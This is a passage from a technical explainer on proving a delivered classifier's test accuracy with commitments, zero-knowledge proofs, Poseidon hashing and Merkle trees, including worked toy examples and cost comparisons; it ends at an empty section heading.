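# Proving a Delivered Machine-Learning Model's Accuracy on a Small Test Set

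## What the supplier claims and what a proof can show

A proof of accuracy is a short file with which the supplier of a machine-learning model can convince a buyer that the model labels a stated share of test examples correctly, while keeping the model secret. It relies on two older cryptographic tools. A commitment fixes the model without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof establishes that a computation on secret data gave the claimed result. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts its history of such proofs in machine learning in 2017 and dates an early proof of accuracy, for decision trees, to 2020. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) introduced a proof of accuracy for convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and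 colleagues, 2022) extended zero-knowledge proofs to networks that classify full-resolution photographs and suggested, among other uses, letting customers check a model's accuracy before buying it.

Suppose a supplier has trained an image classifier with ten million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each weight is an 8-bit integer, so the whole model fits in a file of about ten megabytes. The supplier claims an accuracy of 92%, and the buyer needs at least 90%. The test pool contains 100,000 labelled images, and the two parties will run only some of them, the test sample, inside the proof.

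"Accuracy" has two meanings here. Measured accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the images in the sample. True accuracy is the expected share on new images from the same source. The buyer is paying for true accuracy, which nobody can observe directly.

### The buyer's difficulty

If the supplier keeps the weights private, the buyer cannot run the model to check the claimed 92% accuracy. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a dishonest supplier can make up the model's outputs or their average. The supplier's own documents do little to solve this. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) observe in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that performance reports come from the developers themselves, and that an auditor who relies on a developer's documents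 risks selective reporting. If the supplier hands over the weights for testing, the buyer can measure the accuracy in minutes, but then has a perfect copy and no further reason to pay.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He wrote that a buyer does not know the value of a piece of information until he has it, and that he has then acquired it for free. Arrow suggested that the buyer might instead pay according to the average value of such information in the past. For classifiers, that would mean discounting every claim of 92% accuracy by the usual exaggeration, so honest suppliers would be paid less because others exaggerate.

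The conventional solution is legal protection. Burstein writes in *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property* that a seller with a patent or copyright can disclose freely because a court can stop the buyer from using what he has seen. A contract that allows only testing can protect a weights file in the same way, if the supplier trusts the buyer or the courts. Arrow thought legal protection was only a partial barrier, because it is hard to define an item of information and distinguish it from similar ones. This concern applies well to weights, since a buyer could retrain a copy slightly and present it as new.

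The buyer can also send images to the supplier's server and count the correct answers, but cannot tell which model produced them. The answers could come from a much larger model or from a person who has the labels, and the supplier could deliver a different ten-megabyte model after payment.

### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes for the commonly used SHA-256. According to *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute NIST, it is infeasible to find a file that produces a hash chosen in advance, or to find two different files with the same hash. The hash can therefore serve as a fingerprint of the file. Changing even one of the ten million weights produces a completely different hash.

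To make a commitment, the supplier hashes the weights W together with a long random string r, called the salt, and publishes the result, c = Commit(W; r). *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires any commitment to be binding, which protects the buyer because the supplier cannot later produce different weights that fit the same c, and hiding, which protects the supplier because c reveals nothing about the weights. Hiding depends on the salt because, with a bare hash, anyone who had a guess at the file, such as a public model the supplier might be reselling, could hash the guess and compare it with c.

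### Circuits, witnesses and zkSNARKs

A commitment carries no information about how good the model is. To show that, the supplier has to prove something about a computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues introduce the idea with the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. A citizen can prove that she earns less than the limit without revealing her income. The limit is a public input, a value that everyone sees, and her income is part of the witness, the values that only the prover knows.

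Nothing in the example ties the number the citizen enters to the money she earned, so she could prove the statement about any small number she liked. A working scheme would need an anchor, such as a figure the tax office has signed. For the classifier, the commitment c is the anchor.

Before anyone can prove anything about a computation, someone has to rewrite it as a circuit: a set of equations over whole numbers modulo a large prime, which means that the numbers wrap around at that prime as hours do at twelve. Take one artificial neuron with inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂. Its weighted sum z becomes three equations:

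- a = w₁ · x₁
- b = w₂ · x₂
- z = a + b

The supplier fills in all the values, and the buyer wants assurance that every equation holds. *Proof systems*, a chapter of Zcash's documentation for a widely used family of proofs, defines the witness to include every value the prover supplies, so it contains a, b and z as well as the weights. A naive circuit for a network needs about one multiplication per weight for each image, and many more where a layer reuses its weights across the picture, as convolutional layers do. With ten million weights, such a circuit is very large.

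A zkSNARK is a short proof that all the equations hold. The letters stand for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge", and Thaler (2023) explains each term in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a standard textbook. "Succinct" means that the proof is short. "Non-interactive" means that it is a single message from the prover, so the buyer, or a judge in a later dispute, can check it without asking the supplier anything. Peng and colleagues describe three programs. The first turns the circuit into a proving key and a verification key. The supplier runs the second on the proving key, the public input and the witness to produce the proof. The buyer, who never receives the witness, runs the third on the verification key, the public input and the proof, and gets "accept" or "reject".

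Producing a proof takes far more work than checking one. For the smallest network that Kang and colleagues tried in 2022, a large cloud machine took 163 seconds to prove the result for one image. The proof was 6,528 bytes and took 0.74 seconds to check.

Soundness means that nobody can prove a false statement except with negligible probability. Thaler notes that "proofs" of false statements do exist in an argument (which is what the "A" stands for), but finding one would take an enormous amount of computing power. The buyer's confidence therefore rests on assumptions that certain computations are infeasible. Kang and colleagues list two such assumptions for their system, one of which is that hash collisions are hard to find.

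Zero knowledge protects the supplier. The buyer learns that the statement is true but nothing else about the witness, which includes the weights and every intermediate value in the network.

### The exact statement

Write f_W(x) for the label that the model with weights W gives to image x. The public input consists of the commitment c, the test sample S of n images x with their correct labels y, and a threshold t. The supplier proves:

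> The prover knows weights W and a salt r such that c = Commit(W; r) and f_W(x) = y for at least a fraction t of the n examples (x, y) in S.

For example, if the sample has 1,000 images and the threshold is 91%, the second condition requires at least 910 correct predictions. The circuit that Peng and colleagues describe recomputes the commitment from the secret weights and compares it with the public one. It also runs the model on the test data, calculates its score and compares that score with the threshold.

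The buyer wants 90% true accuracy but can only set a threshold t for measured accuracy, so t usually has to be somewhat above 90% to allow for luck in the choice of images. It also has to be below 92%, or an honest supplier would fail about half the time.

The word "knows" is essential here, because a proof that suitable weights merely exist would establish next to nothing. If a model reaches 92% and has a thousand weights whose lowest bit hardly affects its predictions, switching those bits on and off gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models of nearly the same quality, but there are only 2²⁵⁶ possible 32-byte hashes. So practically every value of c, including one that a supplier computed from a worthless model, is also the hash of good models that nobody will ever find.

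Cryptographers therefore ask for knowledge soundness. In Zcash's formulation, an extractor that could observe exactly how the prover makes the proof must be able to compute the witness. A supplier who produces a valid proof has weights that match c and score at least t. Because the commitment is binding, those weights must be the ones used to create c.

Both conditions must be in one statement about the same W. Otherwise, a supplier could honestly prove "I know what is behind c" and, separately, "I know a model that scores 91% on S" using two different models.

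The model's overall design, f without its weights, is not secret. South and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs implicitly leak the general architecture, for instance whether the model is a convolutional network. What else the buyer learns depends on the wording of the statement. The version above reveals only that the score reaches t. In the protocol of Kang and colleagues, the supplier sends the model's output for every test example, and the buyer works out the accuracy. The buyer can then also look for groups of images on which the model does badly. However, South and colleagues warn that someone could train a copycat model on the published outputs. They suggest an additional circuit that keeps the outputs private and reveals only the score, but this requires more computation and adds code that somebody has to audit. A supplier who has not yet been paid therefore has good reason to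 prefer the threshold version.

### Three questions a buyer should keep apart

A valid proof of a 91% score shows only that the supplier computed the score correctly. It does not show that the score predicts the model's true accuracy, or that the file delivered after payment is the one the supplier scored. A buyer therefore cannot conclude from the proof alone that the delivered model is 91% accurate.

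A proof can establish the model's score on the test sample. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof system for the training of language models, soundness means that a trainer cannot substitute uncommitted weights, change the declared architecture, or claim a score that the committed weights do not reach on the public data. Applied to the classifier, the same property means that a supplier whose model gets 905 of the 1,000 images right cannot prove a score of 910. The supplier also cannot leave out the hard images, because the sample is part of the public input.

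Whether the score predicts true accuracy depends on statistics and timing. Luck and colleagues stress that soundness holds for a fixed statement, and so for one particular set of test data. They showed that a supplier who sees the test data in advance can, without breaking the cryptography, pass with a model that scores over 99% on them and under 30% on fresh examples from the same distribution. Their remedy, which this report calls "commit, then sample", is for the supplier to fix the model before anyone knows which examples the test will use. Some sampling error remains even then, since a model can score above its true accuracy on a finite sample by chance. Wrong labels also cause errors, because the circuit counts agreement with a wrong label as a correct prediction.

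The proof alone does not show that the delivered file is the one that was scored. South and colleagues raise this problem for models that customers use over the internet, where a provider has a motive to advertise one model and run a cheaper one. In a sale, the buyer can check by recomputing the commitment c from the delivered weights and salt and comparing it with the c used in the proof. Without this check, the buyer does not know whether the proof applies to the delivered file.

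### When nobody needs a proof

A proof is needed because the supplier will not show the weights before payment. If the buyer can have the weights first, because a contract protects the supplier well enough or because the weights are public, the buyer should rerun the test instead. One graphics card can run a classifier with ten million weights on all 100,000 images in minutes. The buyer can also break the errors down by class and try his own images.

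The proof is by far the more expensive option. In 2022, Kang and colleagues estimated that proving a small network's accuracy on 600 images would cost about $100, with roughly half of the work going into the commitment to the weights. Proof systems have become much faster since, but Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, still call the prover's overhead in existing systems prohibitive. They are concerned with large cloud models, which customers cannot rerun. A proof can still be worth having for a model of that size when its weights are public, and Luck and colleagues note that it can then take less computation, because with nothing to hide it needs neither zero knowledge nor a commitment. A buyer can rerun a ten-megabyte classifier, so this reason for wanting a proof does not apply.

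A buyer with the weights can verify the arithmetic by rerunning the test, but this doesn't rule out that the supplier trained the model on the test pool. That buyer therefore needs fresh images just as much as a buyer with a proof.

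## Fix the model by publishing its hash

The commitment c ties the accuracy proof to the file that the buyer will receive. The supplier computes c before anyone has chosen the test images, and can still change anything that c does not cover.

### What the commitment has to cover

The hash has to cover all ten million weights, because a tiny change can matter a lot. In *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues (2021) changed a single parameter in a model that met a fairness requirement and got an unfair model with higher accuracy.

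To use the ten million bytes as a classifier, the buyer also needs to know how the layers fit together, what real number each byte stands for, how to prepare an image and what each output means.

| Item | What the supplier could do if it stayed open |
|---|---|
| Weights | Score one model and deliver another |
| Architecture (layers, their order, activation functions) | Write a circuit that contains the right answers |
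| Quantisation scales | Retune the model to the test sample without touching a weight |
| Image preparation (cropping, resizing, brightness) | Prepare the test images in a way that the buyer will not reproduce |
| Class list | Rename the outputs to fit the labels |
| File format (order and packing of the weights) | Blame a failed hash check on the buyer's software |

In the protocol of Kang and colleagues, the supplier fixes the weights with a hash and the architecture with the proof keys, since a verification key works for only one circuit. This works only if the buyer knows which circuit that is. If the supplier makes the keys after learning the test sample and the buyer accepts them without seeing the circuit, the supplier could use a circuit that hashes the committed weights but otherwise ignores them, and reads all 1,000 answers from a built-in list. The proof would be valid and the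 score would be 100%. The buyer therefore needs the circuit's source code before the sample exists.

The architecture is therefore not normally secret. According to Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, earlier systems had no short commitment to a whole network, so the verifier had to know its architecture. Their system treats the network as a graph of matrix operations and keeps the graph private. A supplier that wants to keep its architecture secret would need a similar system.

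The quantisation scales are small and easy to leave out of the hash. Kang and colleagues store each weight as an 8-bit integer q, with a zero point z and a scale s that a whole layer often shares, so the real weight is (q − z) · s. If q is 130 and z is 128, a scale of 0.01 makes the weight 0.02, and a scale of 0.05 makes it 0.10. A supplier who can still choose the scales after seeing the sample can adjust one number per layer, which might be enough to raise a borderline score above the threshold.

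Changing the class list can do more damage. If there are two classes and a model gets 8% of the images right, the supplier can raise that to 92% by swapping the two names. A language model's tokenizer, the table that turns text into the integers the model works on, is a similar weak point.

The salted hash only has to cover the secret items. The supplier can publish the rest in plain text, as long as the buyer has a dated copy from before the draw.

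### What the salt does

The salt stops a buyer from testing guesses at the file against c. Ten megabytes sound like too much to guess, but a supplier may have rounded a public model to 8 bits with a common tool, and then there are only as many candidates as there are tools and settings. (The salt also shields a supplier who is reselling a free model, which the buyer would quite like to know. An accuracy proof does not help with that, and the buyer has to cover it in the contract.)

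The salt has to be long. In the usual construction, which Agrawal and colleagues describe, it comes after the data. A buyer with a candidate file can therefore hash its ten megabytes once, save the hash function's internal state, and then compute only one short hash for each possible salt. A computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit salts in minutes. A random 32-byte salt has too many possible values for anyone to try them all.

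The supplier has to keep the salt as carefully as the weights. The salt is part of the witness, so a supplier who loses it can make no further proofs about c, and the buyer could not recompute c on delivery. If the supplier uses a fresh salt for each buyer, the same model gets a different c each time, and two buyers cannot tell by comparing these values that the classifier is the same.

### Why the circuit has to compute the hash

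The circuit has to recompute c from the hidden weights, because otherwise a supplier could commit to one model and score another. How much computation this takes depends on the hash function.

Ordinary hash functions are awkward to express in a circuit. SHA-256 shuffles, combines and adds 32-bit words, but a circuit can only add and multiply numbers modulo a large prime. Every bit therefore needs its own variable and an equation, b · b = b, that forces it to be 0 or 1. Cryptographers call an equation with one multiplication a constraint, and SHA-256 needs tens of thousands of constraints to hash 64 bytes.

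*Poseidon* (Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues, 2021) introduces a hash function that works directly on the large numbers. The function keeps a short row of them and repeats three operations in rounds: add fixed constants, raise numbers to the fifth power, and multiply the row by a fixed matrix to mix it. Additions and multiplications by constants need almost no constraints in this kind of circuit, while a fifth power takes three (for x², x⁴ and x⁵). To limit the number of fifth powers, most rounds raise only one number in the row.

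One standard version of Poseidon works on a row of five numbers and takes in four new ones per call. It raises all five numbers to a power in each of 8 rounds and one number in each of another 60, which makes 100 powers and, at three constraints each, 300 constraints. For a chain of 30 hashes, each combining two values of about 32 bytes, Grassi and colleagues count 826,020 constraints with SHA-256 and 7,290 with the smallest version of Poseidon, or 27,534 and 243 per hash.

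Poseidon is a much newer design. Ivezic (2026), in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, reports that nobody has published a practical break of the full function with recommended parameters, but that estimates of how much computation an attack would take are still unsettled. In August 2026 Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, announced that the Foundation would use SHA or BLAKE, another conventional family, instead of Poseidon for the base layer of its blockchain. A buyer's more immediate concern is who chose the parameters. Grassi and colleagues warn that letting an attacker choose the constants or the matrix can lead to attacks. In a sale, that attacker could be the supplier, who could score one file and deliver another with the same hash. The buyer should therefore accept only published parameters.

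### Ten million weights

Kang and colleagues' system uses a 254-bit prime, so one number can hold 31 eight-bit weights. The classifier's weights fill 322,581 numbers, and a 31-byte salt fills one more.

| Hash | Bytes per call | Calls | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 64 | 156,251 | 4.3 billion |
| Poseidon, 2 numbers per call | 62 | 161,291 | 39 million |
| Poseidon, 4 numbers per call | 124 | 80,646 | 24 million |
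| Poseidon, 8 numbers per call | 248 | 40,323 | 16 million |

Without packing, at one weight per number, the four-number version would need 2.5 million calls and 750 million constraints.

When weights are packed, the circuit must check that each one lies between 0 and 255. Otherwise the supplier can commit to one set of weights and run the classifier on another. For example, the weights 5 and 3 pack to 5 + 3 · 256 = 773, but so do 261 and 2. In a plain circuit the range check takes eight constraints per weight, 80 million in all, which is more than the hash takes. Newer proof systems, including the one Kang and colleagues use, can instead look each weight up in a table of allowed values.

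The hash makes up a smaller share of the proof when the proof covers more images. In the simplest case, the classifier uses each weight once per image and the circuit uses one constraint per multiplication. One image then takes ten million constraints, and the 24 million for Poseidon are about 71% of the total, not counting range checks. A single proof for 1,000 images still needs only one hash, which makes up about a quarter of one percent of the total. A convolutional network reuses its weights across the picture, so its hash has a smaller share even for one image.

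The supplier would like to put everything into one proof, but that takes too much memory. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving a single prediction of MobileNet, a network with 3.5 million weights, took 151 gigabytes even without a commitment. A supplier who proves one image at a time has to prove the hash again for each image.

Kang and colleagues' 2022 method repeats the Poseidon hash of the weights for every image, so hashing made up about half of their estimated cost. The total estimate rises in proportion to the number of images, from about $100 for 600 images to about $400 for 2,396.

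The hash now accounts for a larger share of the proving work because the rest of the proof has become more efficient. Multiplying an a × n matrix of inputs by an n × b matrix of weights takes a · n · b multiplications. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) checks the product at a random point, using a number of constraints proportional to a · n + n · b. With a = 100 and n = b = 1,000, that is about 1.1 million instead of 100 million. The hash gets no similar reduction, and Lycklama and colleagues describe the link between proof and commitment as a dominant bottleneck in proofs about machine learning.

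One response is to make ordinary hashes faster to prove. *Flock*, by Bünz, Rothblum and Wang (2026), works on bits instead of numbers modulo a large prime, and Rothblum puts its overhead at less than 250 times the work of computing the hashes. Setty (2026) reports proving 401,000 SHA-256 hashes a second on a laptop with a similar approach. At that speed, proving the classifier's 156,251 calls would take about 0.4 seconds, which would remove the main reason for choosing Poseidon. However, the classifier's arithmetic would still be in a large-prime circuit, and the supplier would have to prove that the hashed bits are the weights in that circuit. Flock is also a prototype that its designers do not recommend for production, according to Ivezic.

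### Linking the proof to a commitment without hashing

A commit-and-prove system leaves the hash out of the circuit. The supplier instead uses a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes a polynomial and lets its owner later prove what the polynomial equals at any point. Artemis, by Lycklama and colleagues, is one such system.

1. Before the test, the supplier treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, w(X) = w₁ + w₂X + w₃X² + …, and publishes a commitment c to it. This takes the place of the hash.
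2. To begin a proof, the supplier picks a random number μ, the mask, and commits to it. The supplier then commits, inside the proof system, to all the values in the circuit, including the weights that the classifier uses.
3. Only now do two random numbers, α and β, come into play. In a non-interactive proof, both parties derive them by hashing everything the supplier has sent so far, so the supplier cannot pick them.
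4. The circuit computes ρ = μ + α · w(β) from the classifier's weights, and the supplier reveals ρ.
5. The buyer combines the two published commitments in the same way, mask plus α times c. The commitment scheme allows this, because adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum. The supplier proves that the combined polynomial equals ρ at β.
6. The buyer accepts if both proofs are valid for the same ρ.

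If a model has three weights, 3, 1 and 2, and β is 5, then w(5) = 3 + 1 · 5 + 2 · 25 = 58. A supplier who ran the classifier with 3, 1 and 4 would get 108, which does not match. In the real case, two different polynomials with ten million coefficients agree at fewer than ten million of the roughly 2²⁵⁴ possible values of β, so the chance that a random β gives the same value for both is at most about 1 in 2²³⁰.

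The order of the steps matters because a supplier who knew in advance that β would be 5 could use the weights 8, 0 and 2, which also give 58. This would be easy with ten million weights to adjust and only one equation to satisfy. The mask protects the supplier. Every unmasked value w(β) is an equation about the weights, and even one would let a buyer test a guess at the model, which the salt is meant to prevent. But with a mask alone, a dishonest supplier could hide the difference between two models in it. Multiplying the weights by α, which nobody knows when the supplier commits to μ, prevents this.

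The circuit can compute w(β) with one multiplication per coefficient by working from the inside out: 3 + 5 · (1 + 5 · 2). Poseidon needs 300 constraints for four numbers, or 75 each. Lycklama and colleagues measured the difference on proofs of single predictions and reported the time with each kind of commitment as a multiple of the time without one.

| Model (weights) | No commitment | SHA-256 | Poseidon | Artemis |
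|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (280,000) | 55 s | 20.9× | 3.79× | 1.04× |
| MobileNet (3.5 million) | 1,071 s | out of memory | 3.29× | 1.02× |
| VGG-16 (15 million) | 459 s | out of memory | 11.7× | 1.05× |
| GPT-2 (81 million) | 3,964 s | out of memory | out of memory | 1.08× |

With Poseidon, the hash takes about 70% of the proving time for MobileNet and 91% for VGG-16, which has more weights but needs less computation per weight. The ten-million-weight classifier would probably fall in that range. With Artemis, the commitment would add a few percent.

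LegoSNARK, an earlier system of this kind from 2019, proves that the published commitment and the proof's internal commitment contain the same values. It was slightly faster than Artemis in these tests, with an overhead of at most 5%. However, it depends on a type of commitment that in practice requires a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from a secret and must then destroy the secret. Having many participants reduces the risk, because the setup is secure if even one of them is honest. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses parameters to which more than 75 parties contributed. Artemis can also run without a trusted setup, with an overhead of at most 14% for the supplier, but the buyer's check of a VGG-16 proof then rises from 0.7 to 3.3 seconds.

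### One commitment, many proofs

Since c does not depend on the test images, the supplier can publish it in January, prove a score on 1,000 images in March and prove another on different images in June. Each proof has c among its public inputs, so if the buyer finds the same c in both, they are about the same model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues base an audit procedure on this. A company publishes commitments to its training data and weights once, and later answers questions about them, such as whether a recommender system suppresses certain posts. Each answer comes with a proof that hashes the weights again, since otherwise the company could answer using a different model.

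In Wang's system, which he applied to the language model DeepSeek-V3, the supplier proves once that a weight matrix matches its published hash and reuses that proof in later predictions.

Reusing a commitment is risky if each proof leaks some information about the committed data. Lycklama and colleagues found that several systems reveal an unmasked value of the committed polynomial in every proof. One of them, Icefish, lets a biobank commit to human genetic data for use in many studies, and after enough studies the leaked values would be sufficient to reconstruct the data. The classifier packs 31 weights into each coefficient, so 322,581 such values would be enough to recover every weight. A supplier who proved each of the 100,000 pool images separately would reveal nearly a third of that number. FlashProve, Anthropic's proof system for language models, addresses the same leak by periodically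 renewing the model commitment. Artemis masks the value, so the supplier can keep the same c.

A Poseidon hash also ties the supplier to one family of proof systems, because it is efficient only in circuits that use the prime it was designed for. A supplier who expects to change systems can publish a salted SHA-256 hash of the same weights alongside it. The buyer can check both hashes on delivery. Before delivery, only a proof can show that they belong to the same weights, and the supplier needs to make that proof only once.

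The buyer should insist on a single commitment c for each claim. Otherwise, a supplier could follow "commit, then sample" by committing to a hundred models before the test sample is drawn, and then prove the score of whichever one happened to do best on it.

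## Use a Merkle tree when the model or the test set is large

With a single hash, checking any part of a file means hashing all of it. That hardly matters to a buyer who has ten megabytes of weights, but it matters more when the test uses 600 images from a pool of 100,000. A Merkle tree also produces one short value for the whole file, but anyone can check a single piece against that value with a few extra hashes.

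### Eight pieces by hand

SHA-256 is too laborious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash. The hash of a piece d is (5d + 1) mod 97, and the hash of a pair (a, b) is (3a + 7b + 2) mod 97. Each piece here is a single number, but in practice it would be an image or a block of weights.

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Pieces | 12, 7, 30, 4, 25, 9, 18, 3 |
| Leaf hashes | 61, 36, 54, 21, 29, 46, 91, 16 |
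| Pairs | 49, 20, 23, 96 |
| Pairs of pairs | 95, 64 |
| Root | 56 |

The first leaf hash is 5 · 12 + 1 = 61. Hashing the first pair gives 3 · 61 + 7 · 36 + 2 = 437, which leaves a remainder of 49. The owner of the pieces keeps hashing pairs until one number remains, the root, and publishes it.

Suppose someone asks for the sixth piece. The owner opens it by sending the piece, 9, and the neighbouring hash at each level: 29, 96 and 95. The recipient then works up the tree:

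1. The piece 9 gives the leaf hash 46.
2. The pair (29, 46) gives 23.
3. The pair (23, 96) gives 64.
4. The pair (95, 64) gives 56, which matches the root.

The recipient has not seen the other seven pieces. A piece's position determines the order within each pair, so the owner cannot pass off the sixth piece as the second.

If the sixth piece were 10 instead of 9, its leaf hash would be 51, the hashes above it would be 58 and 72, and the root would be 15.

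With the toy hash, the owner could still pass off 10 as the sixth piece by sending 82 instead of 29 as the first neighbour. The pair (82, 51) hashes to 23, so the rest of the path matches the published root. A real hash function prevents this. If two different pieces led to the same root from the same position, two different inputs somewhere along the path would have the same hash, and finding such a pair for SHA-256 is infeasible.

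The toy hash treats pieces and pairs differently, and a real tree must too. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, specifies a zero byte in front of every piece and a one byte in front of every pair before hashing. Without these prefixes, the owner of an eight-piece tree could claim that it had only four pieces, each made of two leaf hashes side by side. Both files would have the same root, so the root would not commit the owner to a single file. The number of pieces should also be public, because it determines the shape of the tree.

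Each piece also needs its own salt. Without one, anyone could use the hash 29 revealed in the opening above to find the fifth piece, by trying numbers until one gave 29. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proof system for commercial language models that is separate from Anthropic's FlashProve, adds a fresh 32-byte salt to every leaf.

### The test pool

If the owner of the test pool, who may be the buyer or a third party, publishes the pool's Merkle root at the start, the supplier knows that nobody can swap in harder images or false labels later. Each leaf contains one image, its label and a salt. Once the parties have drawn a sample of 600 images, the owner opens only those, and the other 99,400 stay secret and can serve in a later test.

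A tree with 17 levels above the leaves has room for 2¹⁷ = 131,072 pieces, and one with 16 levels has room for only 65,536, so the pool needs 17. Each opening therefore takes one leaf hash and at most 17 node hashes. (In the layout that Laurie and colleagues specify, the tree is slightly lopsided, and the last 32 images need only ten.)

| Task | Leaf hashes | Node hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the whole pool | 100,000 | 99,999 |
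| Check 600 openings one by one | 600 | at most 10,200 |
| Check 600 openings, computing shared nodes once | 600 | at most 5,223 |

The last row is lower because the paths share nodes near the root. The top ten levels contain only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 nodes, and the 600 paths pass through at most 600 nodes on each of the seven levels below.

Counting only hashes understates the saving, because each leaf hash covers a whole image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels takes up about 150 kilobytes, and the 17 hashes in its opening add only 544 bytes. The owner sends about 90 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes.

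If the sample is a public input, both parties can check the openings on an ordinary computer, and the circuit does not need to hash any images. The circuit must check the openings if the images have to stay secret from people who read the proof, as medical scans might. With Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits, and four packed numbers per call, hashing one such image takes about 364,000 constraints, and the 17 node hashes in its opening take about 4,100. The total for 600 images is about 221 million constraints, compared with more than 36 billion for hashing the whole pool in the circuit.

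### The weights

A tree helps much less with the weights. An ordinary network uses every weight for every image, so a full proof of its prediction has to open every piece. This means the circuit hashes the whole file, as it would without a tree, plus the inner nodes. The inner nodes add about 78,000 constraints to the 24 million for a plain Poseidon hash if the weights are split into 323 pieces of 31,000, and almost 20 million if each piece has only 124 weights.

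A tree is still useful for weights in a few situations, such as when the model is a mixture of experts. This kind of model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network that picks a few of them for each input. If the classifier had two million shared weights and eight experts of one million weights each, and used two experts per image, a proof for one image would open four million weights instead of ten million. In Song's system, the prover never reads the experts that a response did not use. The circuit also hides which pieces it opens, because the choice of experts reveals information about the model. The gain is small for an accuracy proof, however. The 600 images will almost certainly use all eight experts between them, so one proof for all the images would have to open the whole file.

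Splitting a proof among several machines is a better reason to use a tree. *NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a language model separately. Each layer's circuit takes the same Merkle root as a public input and opens only that layer's weights. The circuits also commit to the values that pass between layers, and the verifier checks that each layer's output is the next layer's input. Without this check, a dishonest prover could make a valid proof for each layer from unrelated inputs.

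If the classifier had 16 layers of equal size, each machine would hash 625,000 weights, at about 1.5 million constraints, and add four node hashes. With a single hash of the whole file, each of the 16 machines would need 24 million constraints. For so few pieces, the supplier could also publish a plain list of 16 salted hashes, which takes only 512 bytes. The speedup from splitting the work is smaller than the number of pieces. For a 12-layer GPT-2, *NanoZK* projects about 14 minutes for proving the layers one after another and about two minutes on 12 graphics cards. Running the proofs in parallel on one processor was only 2.66 times faster, because they competed for the same memory cache.

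A tree also helps when the supplier updates a single layer. The supplier sends the old and new leaf hashes with one set of four neighbours. If the old leaf hash and these neighbours produce the old root, and the new leaf hash and the same neighbours produce the new root, the buyer knows that the other 15 layers have not changed. The old accuracy proof does not apply to the new root, though, because the new root is a new commitment.

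Finally, a buyer can check a download piece by piece, reject a damaged piece as soon as it arrives, and fetch only that piece again, perhaps from a different server. This hardly matters for a ten-megabyte file, but a 100-gigabyte model split into four-megabyte pieces has 25,000 of them. The opening for each piece takes 15 hashes, or 480 bytes.

### Spot checks

Opening a single piece takes little work, so a buyer might check only some of the pieces. For example, the supplier could record every step of a computation and commit to the record with a Merkle tree. The buyer then picks k steps at random, and the supplier opens them for the buyer to recompute. If a share p of the steps is wrong, all k picks miss the wrong steps with probability (1 − p)ᵏ.

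| Share of wrong pieces | 10 opened | 100 opened | 600 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| 1 piece in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

*Chance that a spot check finds nothing wrong*

When a fixed share of the pieces is wrong, the total number of pieces hardly affects how many the buyer has to open. To reduce the chance of missing the fraud to one in a million, opening 132 pieces is enough if 10% are wrong, and 1,375 if 1% are wrong, whether the record has ten thousand pieces or ten billion.

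A buyer who opens only a few pieces will nearly always miss a single altered one. In a neural network, a supplier can make a wrong prediction count as correct by falsifying only the last step, where the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The buyer would have to open every piece to be practically certain of catching this.

The proof needs more samples if the supplier picks the pieces by hashing the root, which removes the need for an online buyer. A supplier who doesn't like the selection can change a salt to get a new one, as many times as its computers allow. Song assumes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the chance that any of them succeeds to be below 2⁻⁴⁰. If half the work is wrong, this takes 105 samples, since 2⁶⁴ · 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. If 10% is wrong, it takes 691. Song's system samples from three pools (the work on the prompt, the work on the answer, and the choice of each output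 token), so the totals are 315 and 2,073, and proving with the larger number takes about 6.6 times as much computation. At the default threshold of one half, a supplier could skip just under half of the work on every response and still pass.

An error-correcting code can make a single altered weight easy to catch. Song arranges the weights in rows, treats each row as a polynomial, and records its values at four times as many points as the row has entries. Two different such polynomials agree at fewer than a quarter of the points, so changing one weight changes more than three quarters of the recorded values in its row. The Merkle tree then commits to the columns of the resulting table. Each proof opens 123 random columns inside the circuit and compares them with a random combination of the rows that the proof used. Allowing for columns that the supplier may have encoded wrongly, a false combination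 passes with probability 0.55¹²³, or about 1 in 2¹⁰⁶.

The code also means that the circuit no longer has to hash every weight of a dense network. If the classifier's 322,581 packed numbers stood in a square of 568 rows, the 123 columns would contain about 70,000 numbers, roughly a fifth of the total. The supplier still has to multiply all the weights to form the combination, and must also store a much larger table and prove once, at the start, that the encoding is correct.

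### Random paths through a network

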